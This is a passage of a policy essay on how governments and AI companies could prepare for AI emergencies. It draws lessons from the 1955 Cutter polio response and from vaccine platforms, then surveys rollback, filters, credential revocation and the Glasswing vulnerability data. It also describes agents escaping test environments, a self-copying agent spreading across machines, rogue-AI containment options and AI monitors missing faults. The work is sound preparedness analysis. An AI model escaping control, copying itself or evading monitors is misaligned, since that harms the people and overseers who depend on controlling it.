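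In April 1955 American children began receiving a new polio vaccine made from killed virus. By 27 April doctors had reported six cases of polio in children who had received vaccine made by one manufacturer, Cutter Laboratories, and that day Cutter's vaccine was withdrawn. On 28 April the Surgeon General, the head of the Public Health Service, set up a surveillance unit at what is now the CDC. Alexander Langmuir, the founder of the Epidemic Intelligence Service (EIS), directed the unit, and an EIS physician, Neal Nathanson, ran it day to day.

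A committee of experts considered three explanations. The cases might be a coincidence, since some vaccinated children would have caught polio anyway. The injection itself might have provoked paralysis in children already infected, as other vaccines had sometimes done. Or Cutter's vaccine might contain live virus.

To tell these apart, the unit needed the same facts about every case in the country. On 30 April it asked states to telephone or telegraph at least daily with each patient's age, the date and site of the injection, the vaccine's manufacturer and lot number, and the date and site of the first paralysis. EIS officers were available to any state that wanted help. Forty-two of them worked on polio full time or stood ready to do so. They included 29 physicians, six statisticians, four nurses and three veterinarians.

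The Communicable Disease Center's *Poliomyelitis Surveillance Report Number 1* (1955) came out on 1 May, three days after the unit began. It listed 23 cases linked to Cutter's vaccine, 15 of them in California. Paralysis had usually begun in the injected limb, most often eight to ten days after the injection. That made coincidence unlikely, but the injection itself might still have provoked the paralysis. The concentration of cases among recipients of one company's vaccine pointed to live virus instead. So did the polio cases that began to appear in mid-May among relatives of vaccinated children, who had not been injected themselves.

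On 7 May the Surgeon General recommended suspending all polio vaccination, after more than four million injections. Manufacturers could release vaccine again from 13 May, under stricter safety rules. The next day, in *An Estimate of The Extent of the National Problem of Poliomyelitis*, Langmuir, Nathanson and Diamond (1955) blamed Cutter's vaccine for polio cases but judged those after other companies' vaccines coincidental. That second judgment was probably a little too reassuring, because one lot of Wyeth's vaccine later came under strong suspicion, though laboratories never found live virus in it.

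By November the unit had confirmed 204 cases linked to Cutter's vaccine, according to *The Surveillance of Poliomyelitis in the United States in 1955* (Langmuir, Nathanson and Hall, 1955). Of these, 79 were in vaccinated people, 105 in their families and 20 in the wider community. Eleven people died. *The Cutter Incident* (Nathanson and Langmuir, 1963) later raised the total to over 250 cases.

The surveillance unit's main contribution was to show within about two weeks that the danger came mostly from one manufacturer, which made it easier to defend restarting vaccination. Restarting was important because the vaccine worked. In preliminary figures from New York State, the rate of paralytic polio was 4.0 per 100,000 vaccinated children and 20.9 per 100,000 unvaccinated children. The unit played no part in the withdrawal of Cutter's vaccine, which happened the day before the unit was created,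 and it couldn't help the children who had already received live virus.

State health departments and more than 40 laboratories supplied most of the data, so the corps was far from sufficient on its own. But the government probably could not have found and organised 42 suitable people in a few days if they had not already worked for it. The episode also weakens the objection that a corps will only be trained for the last crisis. Officers hired partly to watch for biological attack were useful against a manufacturing failure because both jobs involve finding cases, comparing them and tracing a common source. Specialised equipment such as NEST's helicopters, which would not have helped in 1955, is harder to use in other kinds of emergency.

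### Paying private firms to be on call

The European Union uses a different model for cyberattacks, a reserve of private companies that it vets and contracts in advance. The Cyber Solidarity Act, in force since February 2025, created this Cybersecurity Reserve. Member states, EU institutions and some partner countries can ask it for help when they face a serious attack, and the law requires an answer within 48 hours. In August 2025 the European Commission gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, €36 million to run the reserve for three years.

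The companies' staff handle incidents for paying customers all year, so their skills are less likely to fade. The law also lets the EU convert unused hours of incident response into preventive work, such as testing an organisation's defences, so that money isn't spent on idle capacity.

This model may fall short when many customers need the same people at once. If an attack hits thousands of companies, a security firm's commercial clients will want its best staff just when governments ask for them. A contract can give governments priority, but that doesn't increase the number of experts available. The EU also depends on the firms to keep enough qualified people between emergencies, much as the US government once depended on the owners of its standby vaccine factories.

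### What happens when budgets are tight

All three American corps do useful work in normal years, which weakens the objection that they would sit idle. NEST gets a call or a question from local responders roughly every week. NNSA's *NEST* (2026) describes the team checking for radiation at World Cup events in 11 American cities in the summer of 2026. But ordinary duties may not exercise the rarest skills. Screening a stadium is much better practice for finding radioactive material than for disarming a bomb.

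Those rarer skills require deliberate training, which is easy to postpone. NEST is one of the best-funded emergency teams in the United States, but its funding fell by about 5% in the 2026 fiscal year, to $268 million, and it deferred some training. The Department of Energy's *Defense Nuclear Nonproliferation FY 2027 Congressional Justification* requests $321 million for 2027, partly to catch up, and projects a return to full readiness only in the middle of that fiscal year, around spring 2027.

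The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Emergency Support Team Capabilities* (2026), an order issued in August, is meant to protect readiness in other ways. It requires standard training and proficiency tests, and calls for NEST staff to keep working through government shutdowns where possible. NEST's director may also depart from departmental rules when lives are at stake, as long as a written explanation follows within 24 hours. These measures don't replace missed training, but they remove some delays that expertise alone can't fix.

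The EIS came closer to being dismantled. In February 2025 it had about 140 officers in two classes, according to The Japan Times. The CDC told the newer class to expect termination emails that afternoon and the older class that its status was under review. About 30 officers belonged to the uniformed Public Health Service and were not affected at that point. CBS News' *CDC's "disease detectives" apparently spared in DOGE cuts at health agencies* reported soon after that the officers seemed to have kept their jobs.

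A federal hiring freeze then threatened the next class. The health department eventually granted an exemption, averting a cut that was feared to halve the programme, according to CBS News' *CDC disease detectives exempted from Trump hiring freeze, averting cut to program*. Approval for the annual conference also came so late that staff had about six weeks to plan it instead of the usual six months, the programme's chief told WBHM in *Former CDC staff warn of “a five alarm fire”*.

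Newsday reported that two classes of EIS officers received layoff notices during the government shutdown that October. A former CDC official told the paper that the notices followed the administrative codes of whole units, so it's possible that nobody specifically decided to dismiss outbreak investigators. The notices were evidently reversed, at least for most of the officers, because the CDC still counted 48 members of the class of 2024 the following February.

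The EIS survived but shrank. It had 95 officers in February 2026, about a third fewer than a year earlier. The class that started in July 2026 had 40 places, so if nobody else left, the corps then shrank to 87. Applications fell from 340 for the 2025 class to 274 for the 2026 class. There were still almost seven applicants for every place, but another year or two of threatened layoffs could put off good candidates. The CDC has also lacked stable leadership. It had a Senate-confirmed director for less than a month between January 2025 and early August 2026, according to Partnership for Public Service's *The Cost of Cutting American Science* (2026).

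A corps built on two-year posts is especially easy to shrink, because half of it leaves within a year if the government stops hiring. A permanent staff declines more slowly. The NTSB went from 445 employees in the 2024 fiscal year to 416 in September 2025 because of retirements, other departures and the hiring freeze, according to NTSB's *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026). Rebuilding can take much longer than cutting, because skipping one year's class of recruits leaves a gap in experienced people for decades.

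### Who would respond to an AI emergency?

Governments can draw on existing corps for some kinds of AI misuse. The office that manages NEST wants to develop and keep nuclear experts who can assess the knowledge of nuclear weapons in advanced AI models. Nuclear scientists are well placed to do this, but they could help less if an AI agent were copying itself between data centres.

The government staff with the most relevant skills mostly work at a few young institutions. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff, many of whom worked on law and policy. The American counterpart, a part of NIST now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had much less money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for it in 2024. Its first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, and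 the government renamed it four months later. These teams change quickly, so figures from 2024 and 2025 are only a rough guide to their strength at the end of 2026.

They also pay much less than the companies they test. In 2025, the UK institute advertised salaries of up to £145,000, roughly half of it a special allowance for technical skills. The top of the main US federal pay scale was $195,200, about the same amount. Anthropic was then offering research engineers base salaries above $300,000, plus shares.

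Low pay makes it harder, but not impossible, to recruit experts. The NTSB's chair, Jennifer Homendy, told Congress that some of the agency's experts could "make millions of dollars" elsewhere, according to Flying's *No DOGE Cuts at NTSB, Chair Says*. Yet the agency had grown from the high 300s to 440 people in the previous four years. Some people will accept less money for interesting public work. But AI companies may be harder to compete with than airlines, because they offer researchers access to the newest models as well as higher pay.

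A hundred experts could staff only about three eight-person teams around the clock, perhaps one at each of three affected companies. Keeping eight people on duty at all times takes 1,344 hours of work a week, or about 34 people on 40-hour weeks. The UK institute could staff three such teams only by stopping nearly all its other technical work.

Reservists are one way to add experts. In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created, proposed a civilian digital reserve whose members would work for the government at least 38 days a year. Members of Congress later introduced bills for a similar corps. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time officers, including OpenAI's chief product officer and Meta's chief technology officer. These schemes were mainly meant to give the government technical advice, and a reservist who advises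 on software for a few weeks a year isn't necessarily ready for an emergency. Part-time members of the Nuclear Emergency Support Team can leave for an emergency within hours because they have assigned roles and equipment and drill regularly.

The older corps suggest what AI responders should do on the first day. Suppose several companies report that agents built on the same model are changing security settings without instructions. As in 1955, the responders would first need to work out whether the cases share a cause. The agents might be following instructions planted by an attacker, the companies might have made similar configuration mistakes, or the model might be at fault. The responders could ask every company for the same facts, such as the model version, the permissions each agent had and the time of its first unexplained action. Like a go team, they would save evidence before anyone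 deleted logs or restarted machines. They would also look for the same behaviour at companies that had reported nothing, and tell officials what would stop working if the model were switched off.

Much of this work could begin remotely, which helps because an agent may do most of its damage before experts could arrive in person. But remote work requires secure connections, legal permission to see company data, and people the companies already trust, all of which are hard to arrange within a few hours.

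Reservists who work at AI companies would know the models best, but they have the same weakness as the EU's contracted security firms. In an emergency that involved several companies, their employers would need them too, so a government that relied on them for surge capacity might not get them. Recruiting academics, retired engineers and former company staff could reduce this risk, though they would need to keep working with the newest models to stay current. An arrangement like the NTSB's could also solve part of the problem, with company experts helping to collect the facts while government staff led the investigation and judged the cause.

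## Could any intervention serve AI emergencies as vaccine platforms serve new viruses?

Even well-drilled responders need a remedy to deploy. NIH and Moderna could design a COVID-19 vaccine in days because they only had to change one part of a tested method. Several measures against AI emergencies resemble a vaccine platform in some ways, but none matches it fully.

### What made vaccine platforms fast

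Four conditions explain most of the time that vaccine platforms save. First, most of the method stays the same from one threat to the next, and developers have already tested it. Second, they can use a sample of the threat (for a vaccine, the virus's genetic sequence) to quickly make the part that changes. Third, the threats are similar enough for one method to work against many of them. Fourth, someone has already arranged how to get the remedy to the people who need it.

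The COVID-19 vaccines met the first three conditions well. They met the fourth only partly, because doses were still scarce when regulators authorised them. HIV fails the third condition, which helps explain why it still has no vaccine. A measure that fails one condition can still be useful, but the response will probably stall at that point.

### Acting on a model that someone still controls

Many people use AI models that run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. If such a model starts causing harm, the developer can withdraw it or roll it back to an earlier version, as software companies routinely do with faulty updates. This response needs almost no adapting to the particular emergency, and it reaches every user as soon as the servers switch over. The developer doesn't need to know what went wrong, provided the earlier version doesn't have the same fault. But versions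 that share most of their training may well share the fault, and then the developer has to go further back or take the service offline.

Misuse filters are the closest to vaccines in design. A filter is usually a smaller model that reads users' requests and the main model's replies and blocks those that look dangerous. When investigators discover a new kind of misuse, the developer can take a few confirmed examples, have a model write many variations on them, and retrain the filter using the same procedure as before.

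An updated filter still needs a safety test, because it will also block some harmless requests. Suppose users send 100 million requests a day and 100 of them are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of the dangerous requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the others would stop 95 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones. Some of the harmless requests might come from doctors or security staff working on the emergency.

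An organisation can also revoke an AI agent's credentials, the passwords and digital keys that let it into email, databases or payment systems. Administrators already do this whenever an employee leaves. It works the same way whether an attacker misled the agent, the agent misunderstood its task or something went wrong in its training. Only the list of credentials to revoke changes, and how fast administrators can draw it up depends on the records they already keep. They can cut off one agent in minutes if every agent has its own credentials, but if 200 agents share a key, they have to stop all 200 or spend time working out which one is responsible. Revoking credentials doesn't undo what the agent has already done, and it only removes access that somebody has recorded.

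Cutting off computing power would work against an even wider range of threats, since every AI system runs on chips. Cloud companies can already suspend a customer's account and stop its machines. Privately owned chips are harder to reach. Researchers have proposed chips that report their location or need regular permission to keep running, but manufacturers would have to build in these features before selling the chips. If owners replaced a fifth of their chips with these new ones each year, only 40% of chips would have the features after two years. Cutting off a whole data centre would also disrupt the hospitals and businesses that share it.

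Both revoking credentials and cutting off computing power require responders to know which system is causing the trouble. In a crisis exercise described in *Infinite Potential*, a report from the American research institute RAND, participants played senior US security officials responding to a global cyberattack. They learned only in the second turn, about a week later in game time, that uncontrolled AI agents were behind it. The designers chose that delay, so it isn't an estimate of how long identification would really take. But attribution emerged from the exercise as a key need, and without it responders would lack the equivalent of a virus sample.

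### Protecting the targets instead

None of the measures for hosted models works against a model with downloadable weights. Once a developer publishes the weights, other people can keep copies, and deleting the original files doesn't delete theirs. Cloud companies could refuse to run a dangerous model, but people could still run it on their own machines.

Vaccines have a similar limitation, since they protect the people who might catch a virus but don't remove it from the world. The nearest equivalent for AI is therefore a measure that protects the likely targets. Such a measure can work no matter who controls the model.

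Vaccine platforms would themselves be part of the response to an AI-assisted biological attack. Scientists could read the pathogen's genome and start designing a vaccine, as they did in 2020, but they would face the same delays in testing and production.

Respirators and cleaner indoor air avoid some of that delay because they don't require a sample of the pathogen. They remove particles from the air whatever pathogen the particles carry, so they could protect people in the months before a vaccine arrived, though not against a disease that spreads through water or food. The main difficulty is getting them to people, as in 2020, when the American mask stockpile was nearly empty.

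### AI finds software flaws faster than people can fix them

Software repair also protects targets. Someone who uses AI to break into computers usually needs a flaw in the software, and once the owner fixes a flaw, no attacker can use it. Defenders can search the code for flaws before an attack, so they don't have to wait for a sample of one.

AI has become very good at that search. On one academic test, language models found under 20% of the flaws at the start of 2025 and over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous to release publicly, to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more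 partners in June. Anthropic also scans open-source software, whose code anyone can read and volunteers often maintain.

By late May the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their own software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the main constraint had become checking, reporting and fixing flaws rather than finding them. Outside security firms had to reproduce each flaw and write a report before a maintainer could start on a repair. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

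Anthropic (2026) tracks the open-source work on a public dashboard. The table compares the dashboard's figures for 22 May and 2 November. Coopersmith (2026) copied some of the May figures to a security mailing list at the time, in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| Open-source flaws | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible flaws found by AI | 23,019 | 37,966 |
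| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6% to 12%, but the backlog tripled. Over those 164 days, maintainers received about 21 new reports a day and patched about three. At that pace, they would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if no new reports came in.

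That calculation is too pessimistic, because Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an independent check and some of them are wrong. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had assessed by early November, 19 weren't security flaws and six were minor. If the unchecked reports were wrong as often as those he assessed, clearing the real backlog would still take about two years.

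The security company VulnCheck gave a harsher assessment in November. It counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of findings. Another 4,866 were with maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) also found that between 8 September and 2 November, total findings rose by 11,813, while the number marked as fixed rose by 15.

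Much of the difference between VulnCheck's 217 and the dashboard's 629 comes from the definitions. Cornelißen (2026) explains in *Glasswing* that the dashboard counts every reported flaw for which a maintainer has released a fix, even if the maintainer never answered the report, while VulnCheck counted only flaws labelled "fixed" in the ledger. I think 629 is the better estimate of repairs, though neither number includes what Glasswing's partners fixed in their own products. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws, as Cornelißen points out, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in its models looking useful. Even by the higher count, nearly 90% of the reported flaws have no patch.

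VulnCheck makes a stronger case about the quality of the reports. Anthropic's dashboard gives a "true positive" rate of 94.2%, but this covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had reviewed. It also counts as true positives flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that the maintainer doesn't think worth fixing. Cornelißen cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. When too many reports look urgent, maintainers can't easily tell which flaws to fix first.

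VulnCheck also noted that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws it could attribute to Anthropic. That number could be low because most of the flaws weren't very useful to attackers or because repairs succeeded, so it is weak evidence about whether the work was worthwhile.

Anthropic did not respond to Poireault's request for comment before the article appeared on 11 November. Five days later, Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) announced tighter deadlines, without mentioning VulnCheck. From January 2027, the company will normally wait 30 days instead of 90 before publishing a serious flaw, and 45 days for other flaws. It argues that AI models increasingly find the same flaws independently, so a flaw is unlikely to stay secret for 90 days. VulnCheck's count of duplicates, which rose from two to more than 1,600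 in two months, is consistent with this.

A shorter deadline gives maintainers a reason to hurry but no more time or staff. The serious flaws they had patched by May took two weeks on average, which fits within 30 days, but the problem is the flaws that no one has started to fix. Anthropic plans to include a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and it will negotiate longer deadlines for software that is hard to update, such as software in critical infrastructure.

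### Why some owners fix flaws quickly

People who receive a report of a flaw can fix it much faster when they own the code and have staff to work on it. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. Companies using another Anthropic tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day, compared with three a day in the open-source programme. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies were fixing their own code. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems by the end of November. These counts mix different kinds of flaws, so the exact ratios don't mean much, but the gap is large.

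Red Hat's *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings* describes a prepared software company as having continuous intake of reports, a way to rank them by risk, and repair procedures that staff agreed on in advance. A volunteer working in the evenings lacks this kind of standing capacity. The description is Red Hat's own and includes no figures on speed.

AI could help with the repairs too, and many Glasswing partners already use it to write patches. *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet) tested two leading models of mid-2026 on six serious and complex flaws. A patch counted as successful only if it closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved, and few did. The models often fixed only some of the vulnerable code. The six cases were chosen to be difficult, so they aren't representative,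 and newer models have appeared since. But the results suggest that a skilled person should check an AI's patch before anyone installs it, at least for complex flaws, and the open-source projects are short of skilled people.

OSS Scanner, which Anthropic launched in October, sends reports straight from the model to projects that join, without waiting for human review, so maintainers have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic's *OSS Scanner* describes the service as meant for projects that can already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws. It removes a delay for those projects, but at an overloaded project the reports would wait for maintainers instead.

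Software repair therefore meets some of the four conditions better than others. The search method is fixed and well tested. Many flaws also have a similar form, and about two-thirds of those catalogued on Anthropic's dashboard involve a program reading or writing memory incorrectly. But each repair has to fit a particular program, and a released patch protects only the people who install it. Browsers update themselves, while a water company may need to schedule a shutdown before it can install a patch. Finding flaws faster would save almost no time now, just as designing a vaccine faster would hardly have brought forward the authorisation of December 2020.

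### When an AI has spread around the world

The RAND paper *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three actions the United States might take quickly and by itself if the other measures had failed and an AI outside human control were spreading across the world's computers.

A nuclear-armed state could detonate nuclear weapons in space to produce electromagnetic pulses that damage electronics on the ground. One detonation would create a strong pulse over roughly 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the Earth's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because buildings weaken the pulse and only a real detonation could show the full effect. The pulse might cripple power grids that people need while leaving many computers intact. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the launches for an attack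 on them.

Shutting down the internet would be less destructive, but it has no central switch. To stop traffic from being routed, the government would need to control nearly all of the largest network operators at once, and most are probably abroad. The directory that translates website names into addresses is more centralised. Twelve organisations run its main servers, and nine of them are based in the United States, but Vermeer doubts that losing the directory would stop a capable AI. Physically disconnecting the 10 or 20 largest exchange points and key groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic, but not all of it. Any of these steps would at best contain the AI, and people would then have to remove it without using the internet.

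Vermeer thinks specialised AI programs are more promising, though highly speculative. One type would spread through computers and use up the computing capacity the rogue AI needs, while another would find and delete the rogue AI. The defenders could give their program whole data centres to run on, an advantage the rogue AI might not have. But a program under tight human control might be too restricted to win, and one with more freedom could itself get out of control.

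Vermeer concludes that no existing tool of this kind is likely to be reliable, and that governments should plan and coordinate before a crisis. The paper deliberately leaves out more local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, so it doesn't show that those would fail. It does show that the global options are far from equivalent to a vaccine platform. Nobody has tested them, and a realistic test of the pulse or the shutdown would cause much of the damage that responders hope to avoid.

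### Where the comparison with vaccines breaks down

A virus changes through random mutation and natural selection, but a human attacker can study a defence and try something else the same day, and a sufficiently capable AI agent might too. Filters are especially vulnerable because each update relies on examples of earlier misuse. Suppose attackers need five days to find a new approach, and the developer then needs three days to notice it and update the filter. The attackers succeed on three days out of every eight. If the developer can respond in one day, they succeed on one day in six. Fast updates are therefore useful, but the developer has to keep making them for as long as the attacks continue.

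AI failures may also have too little in common for one remedy to fit many of them. Coronaviruses have similar spike proteins, but two AI agents that each delete a company's records may do so for unrelated reasons. Agents built on the same model are probably the closest equivalent to a virus family, since they may share the model's faults. If they do, one correction to the model might repair thousands of agents. But there's little evidence yet about which failures recur, so it's hard to design a general remedy.

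The side effects also differ. Most vaccine recipients have nothing worse than a sore arm, but switching off an AI system can harm people who depend on it and have no part in the emergency. Suppose withdrawing a model for a day would cost its users $20 million, and officials suspect a fault that would cause $500 million of damage that day. On these figures, withdrawing the model makes sense if officials are more than 4% likely to be right. If users had a substitute that cut their loss to $2 million, the threshold would fall to 0.4%. Arranging substitutes in advance therefore lets officials act sooner, on weaker evidence.

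An AI developer can test a new filter on stored requests within hours, rather than the months vaccine trials take, and then install it on all its servers at once. For models that someone still controls, most of the delay may therefore come from noticing the problem and deciding to act.

The table gives rough judgements of how well each measure meets the four conditions.

| Measure | Method tested beforehand | Quick to adapt | Fits many threats | Delivery arranged | Main limit |
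| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Withdrawing a model or rolling it back | Yes | Yes, if an earlier version is sound | Only faults in hosted models | Yes | Can't recall downloaded copies; harms users who depend on the model |
| Retraining misuse filters | Mostly | Yes, from a few examples | Only similar kinds of misuse | Yes, for hosted models | Opponents adapt |
| Revoking agents' credentials | Yes | Yes, if each agent has its own | Most failures of known agents | Within one organisation | Doesn't undo damage or reach unrecorded access |
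| Cutting off computing power | In cloud services, not in chips | Only once responders know which machines to stop | Nearly all | Partly | Private hardware; harm to others sharing the machines |
| AI-driven software repair | Finding yes, fixing partly | Finding yes, fixing often slow | Many cyberattacks | Good for browsers, poor for much other software | Too few people to check and install repairs |
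| Vaccine platforms | Yes | Design yes, trials no | Well-studied virus families | Partly | Months of trials and production |
| Respirators and cleaner air | Yes | No adaptation needed | Most airborne diseases | Poorly | Stockpiles and installation |
| Global measures against a rogue AI | No | Unknown | Unknown | No | Enormous harm to people, or unproven technology |

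## What plans, institutions and tools exist for an AI emergency?

A developer can withdraw a hosted model quickly once someone with the authority to act knows about a problem. By December 2026, governments and AI companies had written many plans for who should notice problems, whom they should tell and who should decide what to do. Most of these plans were under two years old, and few were binding.

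A written plan is weak evidence of readiness, as Britain's Exercise Alice and the American standby vaccine factories showed. It therefore helps to know whether each AI plan is binding, who funds it and whether people have practised it. Public documents usually show whether a plan is binding, but seldom whether anyone has practised it.

### Preparing before an incident

AI agents at several companies escaped from test environments in the summer of 2026. That October, NIST, NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling such incidents. Johnson (2026) calls them the federal government's most detailed security guidance on AI test environments in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*. The practices cover preparation, detection, response, recovery and reporting. They are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate capable agents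 on long tasks with little supervision, but the agencies think companies that deploy such agents could use them too.

Much of the preparation limits what an agent can reach. The agencies recommend giving an agent only the access its task requires, running it on machines that the operator discards after one use, and letting it contact only approved addresses through a monitored gateway. They tell companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit security mistakes. They also advise companies to plan responses to particular scenarios, build software that enforces those responses automatically, and run drills.

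The guidance covers both control incidents and near-misses, which are events that did not become control incidents but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. Suppose an agent under test finds a working password for a customer's database, but the test ends before the agent uses it. A company that records only incidents would learn nothing from this, even though the next agent might have time to use the password. The agencies want each company to score the severity of incidents and near-misses, but they list severity scores among the areas that need more work.

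China already has an official severity scale for generative AI incidents. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, issued non-binding emergency guidelines for generative AI services. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, the guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and set out what providers should do in each of the four phases of China's emergency system. They also recommend automatic, real-time monitoring of model inputs and outputs.

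China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 is more significant. It lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as hazards that need wide monitoring and prevention. This connects AI to a system that has assigned responsibilities and moved resources in disasters since the early 2000s, experience that a new AI office would lack. But China's AI rules still deal mostly with harmful content and ordinary security problems, and its preparations for an AI catastrophe remain underdeveloped.

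The leading AI companies have their own plans, known as frontier safety policies. Each policy lists dangerous abilities that a future model might have, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, and the safeguards the company will apply if tests find those abilities. Of the 20 companies that promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to publish such a policy, 12 had done so by December 2025. The other eight included all three Chinese companies in the group.

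Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish and follow a policy of this kind, with penalties of up to $1 million. This makes their promises partly binding, but developers can still rewrite them. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate.

These thresholds concern what a model can do, but an emergency may start without any model crossing one. For example, an agent with unremarkable abilities could delete a hospital's records because someone gave it too much access. In October 2026, Axios reported on "day after" planning by AI companies, but outsiders can't easily judge such plans unless the companies publish them.

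The United States also has a national agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #83*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan built around internal controls and independent audits. Audits could reveal a weak response plan before an emergency, but the accord is voluntary, so the government can't force companies to comply with it.

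### Noticing and reporting an incident

Detection depends mostly on AI companies. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that detection relied on tests before release and developers' own monitoring, with few outside checks. A model may behave differently in a test than in real use. Models with downloadable weights are even harder to monitor.

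Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October 2026 that leading developers relied almost exclusively on other AI systems to monitor and restrain models under test, because there was too much data for people to read. The three US agencies warned in their guidance that month against relying on AI monitors alone. Both points seem right. AI monitors can pick out a few suspicious events from millions, but they could miss the events that matter if they share a fault with the model they monitor. People and fixed technical limits therefore have to catch what the monitors miss.

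Once a company knows about an incident, how soon it has to tell a government depends on the place and the kind of harm:

| Rule | Deadline | What triggers it | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53 | 24 hours | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act |
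| New York's RAISE Act | 72 hours | A safety incident | In force from January 2027 |
| EU Code of Practice | 5 days | A serious cybersecurity breach | As above |

These deadlines are short by regulatory standards, but a fast incident could grow much larger before they pass. Suppose an agent has copied itself to 10 machines when its developer notices, and the number then doubles every six hours. It would be on 160 machines after one day, 2,560 after two and about 41,000 after three. For an agent that spreads in hours, the deadlines mainly ensure that governments learn about the incident afterwards. A company may call for help much sooner than the law requires, and in a slower emergency, such as someone using AI to prepare a biological attack, a day's notice could be very valuable.

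The triggers also leave gaps. An agent that spread through data centres without endangering anyone would not trigger California's 24-hour deadline, even though it might be easiest to stop at that point.

In November 2026, US federal officials were still discussing national standards under which AI developers would report safety incidents, according to *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026). They were also looking for ways to let banks, energy firms and emergency services disclose weaknesses and attacks without fear of legal consequences. The EU Code addresses the same fear by stating that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

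Two older laws could help, but the status of both was uncertain. Congress passed a law in 2022 to make owners of critical infrastructure report cyber incidents, but key details were still unsettled in September 2026, as Poireault (2026) reported in *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules*. A 2015 law, which was due to expire in December 2026, lets businesses share information about threats with each other and the government without breaking surveillance rules. If it lapses, a company that sees an agent attacking its network may have to consult its lawyers before warning anyone else.

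### Deciding who is in charge

On 4 October 2026 President Donald Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal work on AI. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), its main task is to keep the United States in the lead while protecting Americans' interests. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force and reports to the president and the White House chief of staff. Other members include the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

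People this senior could settle a dispute between agencies quickly, but the Force looks more like a policy council than an emergency command. Constantin describes it as a group of advisers, and its outreach includes consumers and religious organisations as well as infrastructure owners and AI companies.

The Force also lacks CISA, the civilian agency that infrastructure owners would normally call about a cyberattack, as Geller (2026) points out in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*. CISA still works on AI and helped write the ten practices that came out less than two weeks later. But in an emergency, the Force might have to bring in CISA's contacts and staff after the trouble had started.

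Even a well-chosen group needs to know when to step in. Somani and colleagues found that companies' safety policies had no consistent approach to escalating risks, and that no clear thresholds existed for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Without such thresholds, each company has to decide during an incident whether it is serious enough to involve the government, and the company has commercial reasons to hope it isn't.

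The US agencies want senior company executives to be more involved in decisions to pause or restart a project, after a briefing on the risks. This makes sense for restarting, since a day's delay is usually safe. It could be harmful for pausing if an agent is active at three in the morning and the engineer on duty has to find an executive first. The guidance partly avoids this problem by also recommending automatic responses to scenarios the company has defined in advance.

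In September 2026, the United States also announced a channel with China for communicating about AI incidents. It could be very useful if each government suspected the other of an attack that an uncontrolled AI agent had carried out. The two governments would still have to decide what information to share and which systems to switch off.

### Containing the damage

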